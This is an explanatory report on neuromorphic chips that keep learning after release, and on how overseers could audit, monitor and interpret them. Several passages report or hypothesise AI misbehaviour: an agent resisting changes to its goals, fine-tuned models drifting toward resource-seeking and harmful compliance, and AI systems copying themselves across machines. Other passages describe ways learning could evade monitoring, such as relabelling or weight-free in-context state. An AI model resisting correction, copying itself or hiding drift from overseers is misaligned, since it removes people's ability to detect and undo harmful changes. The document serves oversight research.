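Developers finish preference training before they release a model, and the effects of that training last only as long as the weights stay the same. Some neuromorphic chips can change their own weights during use, which engineers call on-chip plasticity.

### How Loihi 2 changes its own weights

Intel's Loihi 2 has 128 cores. Each one keeps its connections' weights in memory next to a learning engine, a small circuit that can rewrite them. The chip also keeps traces of how recently neurons have fired. After a set number of time steps, the learning engine goes through the connections and applies whatever local rule the programmer has loaded. *Online Few-shot Gesture Learning on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2020) gives the general form of these rules for the first Loihi chip:

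W(t+1) = W(t) + Σ (C · F₁ · F₂ · …)

W is the weight, C is a constant the programmer chooses, and each F is a quantity available at the connection, such as a spike, a trace or a reward. With C = 0.01, a trace of 0.61 and a reward of 1, a single product adds 0.0061 to the weight, the same reward-driven change as in the previous section's example.

Because the weights have limited precision, the chip rounds each one up or down at random, with odds that depend on how close it is to the next step. If the smallest step is 1/128, a change of 0.0061 is 78 percent of a step, so the chip raises the weight by a whole step 78 percent of the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Two identical chips with identical inputs can therefore develop different weights unless engineers also give them the same random numbers.

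### Learning new objects on the chip

In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first system on that chip to learn continually from one example at a time. It recognises everyday objects in videos made for robotics research. A conventional image network with frozen weights runs on a GPU and turns each video frame into 1,280 numbers. Loihi 2 compares these numbers with up to 300 stored examples, or prototypes. Each prototype is a neuron with 1,280 input weights, so the learning layer has 384,000 connections.

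The more closely a neuron's weights match the input, the sooner it fires, and the first neuron to fire silences the rest. In one test, a neuron with a similarity of 0.90 to the input fires at about step 4 and one with a similarity of 0.80 at about step 8. If no neuron reaches 0.71, none fires within the 11 steps allowed, and the chip treats the object as new. An unused neuron then copies the input into its weights, as it also does when a computer beside the chip reports that the predicted label was wrong. Each neuron's weights freeze after one change, because current software doesn't support the full learning rule on the chip.

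Hajizada and colleagues compared the system with methods running on the GPU of a small NVIDIA computer for robots. They measured accuracy on 40 categories after one or 25 video clips of each, and the energy used for one prediction and one update.

| Method | One clip (%) | 25 clips (%) | Energy (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking prototypes on Loihi 2 | 55.4 | 90.0 | 0.05 |
| Conventional prototypes | 57.0 | 93.0 | 9.15 |
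| Replay of stored examples | 55.1 | 90.8 | 17.04 |
| SLDA, a statistical classifier | 54.8 | 96.2 | 20.17 |

The chip also forgot little. When it learned the categories one after another, its accuracy on each fell by an average of 13 points from its peak, compared with 65 points for ordinary fine-tuning of the last layer. The energy figures somewhat understate the whole system's energy use, since they leave out the image network, which uses at least 6.7 millijoules per frame on the GPU.

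A safety test halfway through this experiment would have covered the first 20 categories but none of the neurons the chip added for the next 20. Suppose a warehouse robot with the same design passes a test for keeping away from people, and a worker later teaches it a new kind of shelf. If someone in an orange vest is in the frame during the teaching, the new neuron might respond to orange vests as well as shelves. The test result would still be correct, but only for the weights the robot had when it was tested.

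### The alignment stability problem

An object recogniser has no goals that could change. In *The alignment stability problem*, the researcher Seth Herd considers systems whose goals could. He expects that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and that it will act on its own and keep learning after release. A sufficiently intelligent agent that chooses actions for their consequences would try to stop its goals from changing, because a future version with different goals would no longer pursue the present ones.

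Herd thinks this works well for an agent with one coherent goal. But an AI trained on human preferences might have to balance many goals, and its understanding of those goals could change as it learns. Researchers often illustrate this with an imaginary AI that values diamonds. If it learns enough physics, its idea of what counts as a diamond could shift, even if it never decides to want something else.

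One proposed remedy is to train the AI to accept correction, so that people can notice a change and reverse it. Herd points out that accepting correction is another goal that must stay stable. A commenter suggested that the AI could keep learning what people value, and Herd replied that its interpretation of that task could shift too. In a note added in 2024, he put more hope in AGI that follows instructions, because people could monitor it and correct changes as they occur. This approach works only if people can detect a change and undo it.

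Conventional models face the same problem if they learn after release. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) extends the argument to language models that store memories between sessions. An agent might conclude that some AIs are people and save that as a belief. Its instruction to be helpful and harmless to people would then cover those AIs too, although no weight had changed. But an overseer can read and delete a written note more easily than a belief spread across many weights.

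Further training also causes drift. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more likely to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. Kaplan also cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

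Developers of conventional models can check each update before releasing it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) sets a tolerance for drift and filters out training examples that cause too much. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes training on current preferences with a penalty for moving away from behaviour that developers have validated. A local rule can't calculate such a penalty because it depends on the behaviour of the whole network. A fleet of 10,000 robots that learn on their own chips would contain 10,000 different models, each of which could change between inspections.

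### The argument that neuromorphic systems escape regulation

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that current rules can't cope with neuromorphic chips that keep learning. Regulators assume that auditors can examine a fixed set of weights, but these chips change their weights during use, in forms that are hard to record, freeze or reproduce. Regulators also require records of training data, but a device that learns from its surroundings has no separate training phase and may learn from people who never agreed to take part. Some rules use the number of arithmetic operations spent on training as a rough measure of a model's capability, which Kashif and colleagues consider meaningless for chips that compute with spikes. They also argue that spike activity is unusually hard to explain, a claim discussed in the next section.

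Continual learning is optional on neuromorphic hardware, although their argument treats it as a property of the hardware. *Bio-realistic Neural Network Implementation on Loihi 2 with Izhikevich Neurons* (2023) ran a network with no learning rule. Even when a network learns on the chip, ordinary software may control when it does so. In *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing* (2024), programs on the first Loihi's embedded processors calculated the error, and the weights changed only when the programs had a label to learn from. Whoever controlled those programs could stop the learning. An overseer would still need some assurance that the device's owner hadn't turned it back on.

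Digital chips don't prevent copying either. Loihi 2's embedded processors can read and rewrite weights. Hajizada and colleagues avoid doing this at every update because it would slow the chip down, but an occasional snapshot would add little delay. Their 384,000 weights take up 384 kilobytes at 8 bits each, and a full chip's 120 million would take about 120 megabytes. An exact copy would also need the neurons' potentials, the activity traces and any labels stored outside the chip. With all of this saved, an overseer could test the copy on another chip or restore an earlier version.

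Keeping data records is also more practical than Kashif and colleagues suggest when they call auditing such data "virtually impossible". The longer of the two experiments used about 60,000 video frames. If each of the 1,280 numbers per frame took one byte, a log of everything the chip received would take about 77 megabytes. Hajizada and colleagues report that fixing the random choices makes repeated runs match bit for bit. An auditor with the log could therefore replay the learning and find the frame that led to a mistake.

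In this system the weights are a partial record, since each neuron stores a rounded copy of one input. An overseer could undo a bad lesson by clearing the neuron that stored it, which would be much harder in a network where every update changed thousands of shared weights. The full learning rule blends many inputs into each neuron, so it would lose some of this advantage. An overseer also can't tell from a log whether the people in the frames agreed to appear in them, and keeping a log creates a privacy risk.

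The EU AI Act already allows for some learning after release. Under Article 43, the provider of a high-risk system can specify in advance how the system may change, and changes within those limits don't require a new assessment. Regulators would still need a way to tell when a device had gone beyond the limits.

### Counting changed weights

Kashif and colleagues propose a simple statistic for this, the weight-change ratio:

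weight-change ratio = connections changed in a given period / total connections

If 2,000 of a chip's 1,000,000 connections change between two checks, its change ratio is 0.2 percent. Many neuromorphic chips can reportedly set a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a connection, so a device could report this ratio without revealing its weights. A low, steady ratio would indicate a mostly frozen model, and a sudden rise could mean new learning or tampering. If the device is supposed to be frozen, any value above zero needs an explanation.

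The ratio is much less informative about a device that is supposed to learn. On average, 564 of the 1,280 numbers describing a video frame are nonzero, so adding a neuron to the Loihi 2 system changes about 564 of the system's 384,000 connections, a ratio of 0.15 percent. The ratio would be about the same whether the neuron had learned to recognize a new kind of mug or to treat orange vests as shelves. The labels are stored on a separate computer, so someone could relabel every knife as a toy and the ratio would stay at zero.

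Even the size of each weight change would be a poor guide to its effect. The LIF neuron from the first section does not fire at a constant input of 0.10, but if a larger weight raises the input to 0.11, it fires every 23 steps. Raising the input from 0.30 to 0.35, a change five times as large, does not change its spikes. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, can change thousands of weights without altering the network's output.

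Small changes also add up. If a chip changes a random 0.2 percent of its connections in each period, it will have changed about 63 percent of them at least once after 500 periods (1 − 0.998^500), even though the share changed per period stayed low and steady. An auditor should therefore also compare the current weights with those that passed the safety test.

Some weight changes aren't learning in the usual sense. *On-Chip Learning via Transformer In-Context Learning* (2024) runs a transformer's attention on Loihi 2 by writing information about earlier words into the chip's weights. A GPU would hold the same information in temporary memory and discard it after the conversation. On Loihi 2, the ratio would rise whenever the model read a long document.

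Kaplan measures behaviour instead. He asks a model questions about matters such as accepting shutdown, each in six wordings, before and after a change to the model. To estimate the noise, he first compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. He then trains models on known proportions of harmful advice to find the smallest shift the test can detect. With a modest number of questions, the test reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points.

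An overseer could use the weight-change ratio to decide when a device needs a test like this. The test also has weaknesses. An overall score across many kinds of behaviour missed changes that were clear in particular kinds. One of Kaplan's models, which reasons before it answers, also showed almost no change until 90 percent of its training advice was harmful. When he switched the reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share increased.

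Looking inside the network isn't a lasting solution either, because the findings can go out of date. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, trained a small conventional network on a series of artificial tasks. Later tasks were most likely to overwrite features that the network represented weakly and that overlapped heavily with others. If such a feature helped a robot recognise danger, an auditor who found it couldn't assume it would still be there a few months later.

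### Compute thresholds and the NorthPole comparison

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are arithmetic steps on numbers with fractional parts. Kashif and colleagues argue that such thresholds could miss powerful neuromorphic systems. Their main evidence is a comparison between IBM's NorthPole and NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, each running a language model with 3 billion parameters.

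| | NorthPole | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 16 | 1 |
| Power per card | 42 watts | 700 watts |
| Tokens per second per card | 1,772 | 406 |
| Tokens per second per watt | 42.19 | 0.58 |
| Sequences processed at once | 28 | 1 |
| Precision of activations | 4 bits | 16 bits |

NorthPole is about 73 times as efficient, but the last two rows explain some of that. When a GPU produces one sequence at a time, much of its work is fetching weights, and it could use each fetched weight for many sequences at once. In the best case for the H100, it would have handled 28 sequences at once with the same speed per sequence and the same total power. Its figure would then have been 16.2, and NorthPole would have been 2.6 times as efficient.

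The comparison also has little to do with the threshold, because it measures the energy used to run a finished model, whereas the EU counts the operations used to train one. The model is a conventional transformer, and NorthPole doesn't use spikes. Producing a token takes roughly 6 billion operations on either chip, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025) describes NorthPole as a research prototype for running AI models. A developer would normally train those models on GPUs, where counting operations is straightforward.

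A very large network trained entirely on spiking chips would be a better test of the argument. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Rager and Webster estimate that one synaptic operation, the work done when a spike reaches a connection, is equivalent to about ten FLOPs, so the EU threshold corresponds to 10^24 synaptic operations. Intel rates Hala Point at more than 380 trillion of these per second, and at that rate it would take about 80 years to reach the threshold. Rager and Webster base the conversion on a single comparison using handwritten digits, and they warn that it could differ for other tasks. Even if it's off by a factor of ten, no machine like Hala Point could reach the threshold soon.

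The law's wording may leave a bigger gap. The EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as one involving floating-point numbers. Taken literally, this definition excludes the whole-number additions that many spiking chips perform. California's 2025 law on frontier AI avoids the problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

Conversion could also hide some of the training. Pan and colleagues retrained SpikingBrain2.0's 5 billion parameters on 14 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 4 × 10^20 operations, a tiny fraction of the threshold. But most of the model's knowledge came from the earlier training of Qwen3-4B. Regulators would have to count both stages, as they would when a developer builds one conventional model from another.

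Kashif and colleagues suggest that manufacturers publish the energy used per output, as an alternative to counting operations. This would help buyers compare chips, but it is a poor measure of danger. The language model in the NorthPole comparison could do as much harm on either chip, despite the large difference in energy use.

Several of the rules they discuss no longer applied when their paper appeared in February 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI, which had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department withdrew the 2025 chip-export rule in May of that year, days before most companies had to comply. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework is still available but has always been voluntary. The EU AI Act is therefore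 the only binding law still in force among their main examples.

### Analog chips and self-assembled networks

Kashif and colleagues' argument fits analog hardware much better, because no two analog components are exactly alike. An engineer can measure the weights on one chip and program them into another, but the second chip will compute slightly different sums.

Suppose an analog version of the LIF neuron receives an input of 0.11 and fires every 23 steps. On a second chip, the components that carry the input conduct 10 percent less (a figure chosen only for illustration), so the input is 0.099 and the neuron never fires. Calibration can reduce such differences, but they return as components drift with age and temperature. Although most of these differences would have little effect on average accuracy, an overseer would worry about the rare input that makes one chip behave safely and its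 supposed copy behave dangerously.

If a manufacturer tests a random sample of 300 chips and all of them pass, it can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent (3 divided by 300) of the batch would fail. This works for chips that vary but don't learn. Once each chip starts learning from its own surroundings, the sample no longer represents the batch.

Rager and Webster describe a more extreme kind of hardware, the self-assembled nanowire network. Researchers make one by placing a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface. The wires settle at random, and the junctions where they cross behave like memristors. Because each device is wired differently, a list of weights from one would be meaningless on another. Manufacturing could be cheap because it doesn't need the precision of ordinary chip-making. Rager and Webster worry that governments would have trouble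 monitoring who was building what if hobbyists could eventually buy kits.

Nobody can yet train the wiring itself reliably, and the networks mostly have short-term memory. Researchers usually leave the wires as they are and train a simple conventional layer to interpret the wires' signals. Rager and Webster expect future devices to use physics-aware training, which has already been used to train crystals and microphones to classify sounds and images. A digital computer feeds adjustable settings into the physical device along with the input and uses backpropagation to improve them. After training, the device can work without the computer.

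Physics-aware training would give an overseer a record of the device's settings, since they start out as ordinary digital numbers. Rager and Webster suggest that the training computer could also help researchers understand what the wires do. But the settings suit only the device that produced them, and the record gradually becomes less accurate if the wires keep changing in use.

### Mortal computation

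Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, calls this kind of computation "mortal". An ordinary program can outlive any machine that runs it, but in mortal computation, as *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains, software and hardware are no longer clearly separate, so the knowledge in the weights disappears when the hardware fails. Developers give up the ability to copy a trained network to millions of machines, and in return they could save a great deal of energy.

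The main thing an overseer loses is the ability to make an exact copy. Evaluators would have to run their trials one after another on the original device. If it kept learning, every trial might change it, and a test of whether it could be tricked might teach it something about the trick. Overseers couldn't restore an earlier version after a failed repair. A serious accident might destroy the device and, with it, the evidence investigators need.

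The same property would limit what a dangerous AI could do. An AI running on ordinary servers could copy its weights, and with them everything it had learned, to other machines. Thousands of copies could also learn different things and then combine their weight changes. A mortal AI could do neither, and a thief would gain little from stealing a list of its weights. A fault that one device developed through learning wouldn't automatically appear in the others.

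This protection has gaps. A second device could learn to imitate the first by training on its answers, much as SpikingMamba learned from Mamba2. The imitation would take time and would only be approximate, but it might be good enough to spread harmful abilities. A mortal AI with internet access could also write ordinary software or direct conventional AI systems, which can easily copy themselves. Devices given the same training would probably share many flaws, even though their weights differed.

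For sensors and small robots, losing the exact copy seems the more serious problem, because such systems cannot copy themselves anyway. The limit on copying would matter more for a highly capable AI, but so would thorough testing. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid mortal hardware for their most capable systems, since they would have to train every device separately instead of training one model and selling access to many copies. If a mortal device began to behave suspiciously, its owners might be tempted to keep it running, because scrapping it would destroy everything it had learned.

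## Reading what a spiking network computes

An overseer with a copy of a spiking network can test it on as many inputs as time allows, but only in situations that someone thought of. If people could also read the network's internal activity, they might find a problem before it affected behaviour. How hard this is depends on what they record and how much of the network's information appears in its spikes.

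### What there is to record

An investigator can record spike trains, which show the time steps at which each neuron fired, along with the membrane potentials and the weights. In some networks each connection also has a delay, the number of time steps a spike takes to arrive.

On a GPU, software can save all of this. On a neuromorphic chip, spikes are usually the easiest to collect, because the chip already sends them from neuron to neuron. They also take up less space than potentials. For 8,000 neurons over 40,000 time steps, spikes need 40 megabytes at one bit per neuron per time step, while 16-bit potentials need 640 megabytes. An analog chip holds its potentials as voltages, so recording them requires extra measuring circuits.

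A record of spikes alone can leave out part of the network's state. The LIF neuron from the first section keeps 90 percent of its potential from one step to the next and fires at a threshold of 1. With a constant input of 0.05 its potential levels off at 0.5, and with a constant input of 0.09 it levels off at 0.9. Both spike trains are empty because neither potential reaches the threshold. A single added pulse of 0.2 then raises the first potential to 0.7, which is still too low to fire, and the second to 1.1, which makes the neuron fire. An investigator with only the spikes would see the same pulse produce two different results and could not explain why.

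Delays matter for a similar reason. This neuron fires if two pulses of 0.6 arrive one step apart, but not if they arrive five steps apart. Suppose two other neurons send those pulses five steps apart, but the first pulse's connection has four more steps of delay than the second's. The pulses then arrive one step apart and the neuron fires. Someone who didn't know the delays couldn't make sense of this.

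### Maps of what the network responded to

Many early attempts to explain spiking networks produced heatmaps, which colour the parts of an input that seem to have mattered. Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*, built theirs from the gaps between spikes. In the brain, spikes that come close together are more likely to make the next neuron fire, as they are in the LIF neuron. Kim and Panda therefore gave each neuron a score that is high if it has fired several times recently:

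N(t) = Σ e^(−γ(t − t′))

The sum is over the neuron's earlier spikes, each at a time t′, and γ sets how quickly their contributions shrink with age. With γ = 0.5, a neuron that fired one and two time steps ago scores 0.61 + 0.37 = 0.98, while one that fired eight and ten steps ago scores 0.03. The heatmap's value at each image position is the sum of the scores of the neurons firing there at that time step.

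The method needs neither gradients nor the correct answer. In an 11-layer image classifier, the maps for a picture of a lion highlighted its eyes and nose in an early layer and its whole face in a deeper one. Kim and Panda compared the maps with those from Grad-CAM, an established heatmap method, applied to a conventional network. The match was worst with γ = 0, which counts all earlier spikes equally, so weighting spikes by their timing improved the match. But a match with another network's heatmap is weak evidence about what the spiking network relied on.

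Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023), in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, ran a more direct test. They took 600 photographs that a small spiking network had classified correctly, deleted the input spikes that a map rated most important, and measured how fast accuracy fell. Accuracy fell more slowly with Kim and Panda's maps than with random deletion. It fell faster than with random deletion when the maps were inverted, so that the least active regions counted as the most important. On hand gestures filmed with an event camera, which records changes in brightness as spikes, the original maps did better than the inverted ones.

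One likely reason is that a neuron can spike often without having much influence on the result. It may also push the result the other way, since spikes that travel along a negative weight lower the next neuron's potential. These cases look the same on a map of activity.

Bitar and colleagues' own method estimates influence with the same surrogate gradients that developers use in training:

1. Encode the image as spikes and run the network.
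2. Find the output neuron with the most spikes, which is the network's answer, and use its spike count as the score.
3. Work backward from the score with surrogate gradients to estimate how much it would change if a spike appeared or disappeared at each position and time step.
4. Add up the estimates over time to get an ordinary two-dimensional heatmap.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but a spike is either present or absent. A refined version therefore starts with an empty recording, adds more and more of the original time steps, and combines the gradients along the way. On the gestures, deleting the top 5 percent or less of possible spike positions was enough to eliminate the network's support for its original answer. The simple version took about 0.03 seconds per photograph and the refined one 1.5 seconds. LIME, which treats the network as a black box and tests altered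 inputs, took 50 seconds. The black-box methods were slower but better at finding the pixels that mattered.

These maps depend heavily on how the image is encoded as spikes. When Bitar and colleagues encoded the same photographs in four ways, the code based on time to first spike gave fairly clear clusters, while two of the others gave maps that looked like noise. The networks may have learned different things from each code, or summing over time may suit some codes badly, and an auditor who saw only the heatmaps couldn't tell which. Kim and Panda also found that errors in surrogate gradients build up over many layers and blur the map, so results from Bitar and colleagues' small networks may not carry over to deep ones.

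Maps built only from activity, such as Kim and Panda's, leave out the effect of missing spikes, which let the next neuron's potential leak away. In *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023) gave each missing spike a small negative score, with a magnitude equal to the score of a spike at that moment divided by the number of neurons in the layer. In a layer of 100 neurons, a missing spike counts for −0.01 times as much as a real one. They tested this on artificial data with a known rule and on recordings from sensors in two people's homes, and found that counting missing spikes gave better explanations.

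The method also uses the weights and the potentials of the output neurons, but not those of the hidden neurons. Two hidden neurons with potentials of 0.5 and 0.9 would therefore get the same score if their outgoing weights were equal, even though the second is about to fire.

### Groups of neurons that fire together

Neuroscientists often study groups of neurons that fire together more often than chance predicts. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), by researchers at the University of Crete, Harvard Medical School and other institutions, applies this approach to a spiking version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The network has 11.2 million parameters and correctly classifies 72 percent of the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. It processes each image over four time steps, and its neurons fire rarely, about 0.072 times per image on average.

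The researchers ran all 10,000 test images through the network, which gave each neuron a spike train of 40,000 steps. They recorded about 8,000 neurons per layer and compared each neuron with those in the layer before it, using a measure called the spike time tiling coefficient:

STTC = ½ · [(P_A − T_B)/(1 − P_A·T_B) + (P_B − T_A)/(1 − P_B·T_A)]

P_A is the share of neuron A's spikes that coincide with a spike from B, and T_B is the share of time steps in which B fires. Suppose both neurons fire in 2 percent of the steps. If they are unrelated, about 2 percent of A's spikes coincide with B's and the coefficient is 0. If half of A's spikes coincide with B's, the coefficient is (0.5 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.48. Neuroscientists like this measure because it depends little on how often the neurons fire.

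To estimate the coefficient expected by chance, the researchers recalculated it 150 times for each pair after shifting the spike trains in time by random amounts. The shifts preserve each neuron's firing rate but break up any real coincidences between spikes. A pair counted as connected if its original coefficient was more than four standard deviations above the average of the shifted values. Between 7 and 8 percent of pairs passed in the early and middle layers, and about 14 percent near the end. If the shifted values follow a bell curve, only about 0.003 percent of pairs would pass by chance.

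A neuron's group is the set of neurons in the previous layer that are connected to it. A typical neuron stayed almost silent until between 5 and 16 percent of its group fired in the same step, and then its probability of firing rose steeply. Events this large are rare, and on average the rise began only in the largest 8 percent of events. A neuron's firing reliably matched the category of the image only when much of its group had fired. The researchers had earlier found curves of the same shape in the visual cortex of mice, although there the rise began at about 33 percent.

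They also asked whether it matters which members of the group fire. They trained several kinds of classifier to predict a neuron's spikes from the number of group members firing or from the full list of which ones fired. The full list gave only slightly better predictions, so an investigator can use one number in place of hundreds of spike trains. This doesn't mean the neurons are interchangeable, because the researchers had already used their identities to decide who belonged to the group.

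Three controls support the idea that these groups reflect something the network learned:

| Control | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of the same size made of unconnected neurons | The researchers used their response as the baseline for comparison | The real groups were chosen for their correlation with the neuron, so they should do better |
| Four separate batches of images | The curves hardly changed | The groups came from all 10,000 images, including those in each batch |
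| Shuffled weights within each layer | The characteristic curves disappeared, and deep layers formed no coherent groups | Shuffling also silenced most neurons |

The curves also don't describe every neuron. In the batch test, the researchers left out neurons whose responses didn't fit the curve well. That removed 11 neurons near the end of the network but 5,946 of the roughly 8,000 in a middle layer.

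They also excluded neurons that fired fewer than 0.01 times per image, or fewer than 100 times in the whole test, because such neurons provide too little data. These made up about 9.5 percent of each layer. Excluding them is sensible for most purposes, but it could matter for safety, because a neuron that responds only to a rare and dangerous situation would also be excluded.

The largest limitation is that all of this evidence is correlational. Two neurons may fire together because both respond to fur, without either affecting the other, and many groups included neurons with no direct connection to the neuron in question. The researchers leave it to future work to silence a group and see what changes.

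### Probing a state that never spikes

Probes, small models that predict a property from a network's activity, can recover numbers as well as categories. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (Shen, Wu and Chen, 2026) reports one of the clearest probe results for a spiking network. The network, DendriCL, has one main layer and about 750,000 parameters. It learns from examples in its input without changing its weights, much as a chatbot picks up a pattern within a conversation.

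In the main task, each problem has 20 hidden numbers. The network receives 40 examples, each with 20 random inputs and an answer. The answer is the sum of each input multiplied by its matching hidden number, plus a little noise. The network must then predict the answer for a new set of inputs.

An ordinary LIF neuron is badly suited to this because it has a single potential that resets at every spike. DendriCL has an additional state of 384 numbers that spikes don't reset, modelled on the upper branch of a type of brain cell. After each example, the state changes according to this rule:

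u(t+1) = α·u(t) + γ·(y − ŷ)·W·x

Here u is the state, x holds the inputs, y is the true answer and ŷ is the prediction from the current state. W is a fixed set of weights, α is a leak close to 1 and γ is a step size. Suppose there is only one hidden number, 2, and that every input is 1, W and α are 1 and γ is 0.1. The state starts at 0, so the first error is 2 and the state rises to 0.2. The next error is 1.8 and the state rises to 0.38. It keeps moving closer to 2. Engineers have used this method, called least mean squares, since 1960.

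Shen and colleagues ran the trained network on 1,500 new problems and calculated what least mean squares would have estimated from the same examples. They fitted a linear probe on half the problems to recover that estimate from the network's state, and tested it on the other half. The R² was 0.93 for the estimate and 0.84 for the hidden numbers themselves, where 1 would mean perfect recovery and 0 would mean no better than always guessing the average.

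They also ran the probe after each example on an easier version with 10 hidden numbers and 20 examples:

| Examples seen | R² for the least-mean-squares estimate | R² for the hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 19 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The network's state therefore tracks the estimate throughout the computation, rather than just reaching the right answer at the end by a different method. An investigator could stop the network halfway through a problem and read off the current estimate.

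The result is much less informative about whether people could read an unfamiliar spiking network. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, they wrote the learning rule into the architecture, and training only tuned the leak, the step size and the weights around it. The probe confirms that the trained network follows an equation its designers already knew. By contrast, when researchers found similar estimates inside transformers, training had produced the method without anyone building it in.

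The probe reads the 384-number state, which never fires itself but reaches the rest of the network through neurons that do. A version of DendriCL without spikes scored slightly better on the main task after the same amount of training, 0.83 against 0.81. Shen and colleagues conclude that the separate state, not the spiking, makes the learning possible. They also trained a plain LIF network, which learned the task less well and much less consistently on harder versions. They suspect that it stores what it has learned in the joint firing pattern of many neurons, which they describe as much less regular. That would be harder to probe, and the plain LIF network is closer to what most people mean by a spiking network.

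Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that any probe may decode information that the network does not use. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. DendriCL's wiring gives good reason to think that the network does use its estimate. A stronger test would be to replace the state with one from a different problem and see whether the prediction changes to match.

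DendriCL also shows how an overseer could fail to notice that a network is learning. The weight-change ratio from the previous section would stay at zero because no weights change, and a recording of the spikes would contain only indirect traces of the estimate. To find out what such a network had learned since its last inspection, the overseer would have to record its membrane states.

### Methods built for conventional language models

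Research on conventional networks has moved beyond heatmaps and probes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a shift toward breaking activity down into features, tracing the circuits that connect them, and changing them to see what happens.

A common tool for the first step is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the original network's activations from a large collection of features, using only a few at a time. If it works, one feature might be active for legal language and another for mentions of Paris, even though no single neuron corresponds to either. Researchers then test a feature by removing it, strengthening it or replacing its value with the one it takes on another input.

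These methods have serious weaknesses. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that research was limited to toy models or small parts of larger ones. Hu and colleagues add that two sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can find different features. Interventions can also mislead, because when researchers switch off one component of a language model, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the component was unimportant.

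Investigators could use all of these methods on a spiking network, but time complicates them. A sparse autoencoder for a LIF network could take spikes, spike counts or potentials, from one time step or several, and each choice could give different features. An autoencoder given only spikes would miss the difference between a silent neuron with a potential of 0.5 and one with a potential of 0.9.

Interventions are also less straightforward. The example neuron with a constant input of 0.3 fires at step 4 and again at step 8. Suppose an investigator wants to know what the first spike does. If she deletes it on its way to the next neuron, the example neuron still resets and fires at step 8. If she instead stops the neuron from firing at step 4, it doesn't reset, so its potential of 1.03 carries over and it fires at step 5 and again at step 9. This delays both spikes by one step instead of removing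 the first, and an investigator who didn't notice could conclude that the first spike hardly mattered.

Today's spiking language models avoid most of these complications. The neurons in SpikingMamba and SpikingBrain2.0 keep no state from one word to the next, and their spikes only encode whole numbers. Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on these numbers, or replace one with another, much as they would in a conventional model with rounded activations.

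Someone would still have to show that the features are as clear and as useful as in a conventional model. The spiking networks in the studies above classify images, gestures or sensor readings, or solve artificial problems, and none is a language model. SpikingBrain2.0 is about 450 times the size of the largest, the spiking ResNet-18. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether people could find something like a tendency to deceive in a spiking language model.

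### Whether sparse spikes are easier to read

Kashif and colleagues expect spiking networks on neuromorphic chips to be much harder to explain than conventional ones. They argue that to show what a network had attended to, an investigator would have to relate the spike trains of millions of neurons at microsecond intervals, and that the result would keep changing and be "unintelligible in human time". They want auditors to abandon heatmaps of important features and instead study the network as a dynamical system, examining which states it settles into, which neurons fire in rhythm and how large a disturbance it can absorb.

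They argue this but don't test it. Bitar and colleagues' heatmaps show that feature attribution is at least possible on small networks. The amount of activity is also a weak objection, because researchers already use software to reduce a large transformer's raw activations to something manageable. Microsecond timing would be a problem on a chip without a common clock, but spiking networks run in numbered steps on GPUs and on Loihi 2.

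Their proposed alternative, dynamical analysis, is still a good one. The silent example neuron is a simple dynamical system. With a constant input of 0.05 it settles at 0.5, it loses a tenth of any disturbance at each step, and it needs an extra pulse of 0.5 to fire. This describes the neuron better than its empty spike train does. DendriCL works the same way on a larger scale. Its leak settled at 0.997 per step in the main task, so the leak alone would take about 230 steps to halve the state, and an auditor could work this out from a single parameter. Dynamical analysis isn't specific to spikes, though. Hu and colleagues list it among the methods for conventional networks whose computation unfolds over time, and investigators can use it alongside feature attribution.

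The first argument that spiking networks are easier to read is that they produce few spikes. In the spiking ResNet-18, a layer of 8,000 neurons produces about 580 spikes per image, which fill less than 2 percent of the available positions. Each spike is either there or not, so investigators don't have to decide how large an activation must be before it counts. They can also use methods that neuroscientists have refined over decades, under much better conditions, since they can record every neuron and repeat an experiment exactly.

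Some spiking networks have readable parameters as well. *ChronoSpike* (Jahin, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network for data that changes over time, such as citation records. Between 83 and 88 percent of its possible spikes did not occur. Its neurons learned different leaks, which indicate how long each neuron retains its input. But the network uses a conventional transformer to combine information over long periods, so the leaks explain only part of its memory.

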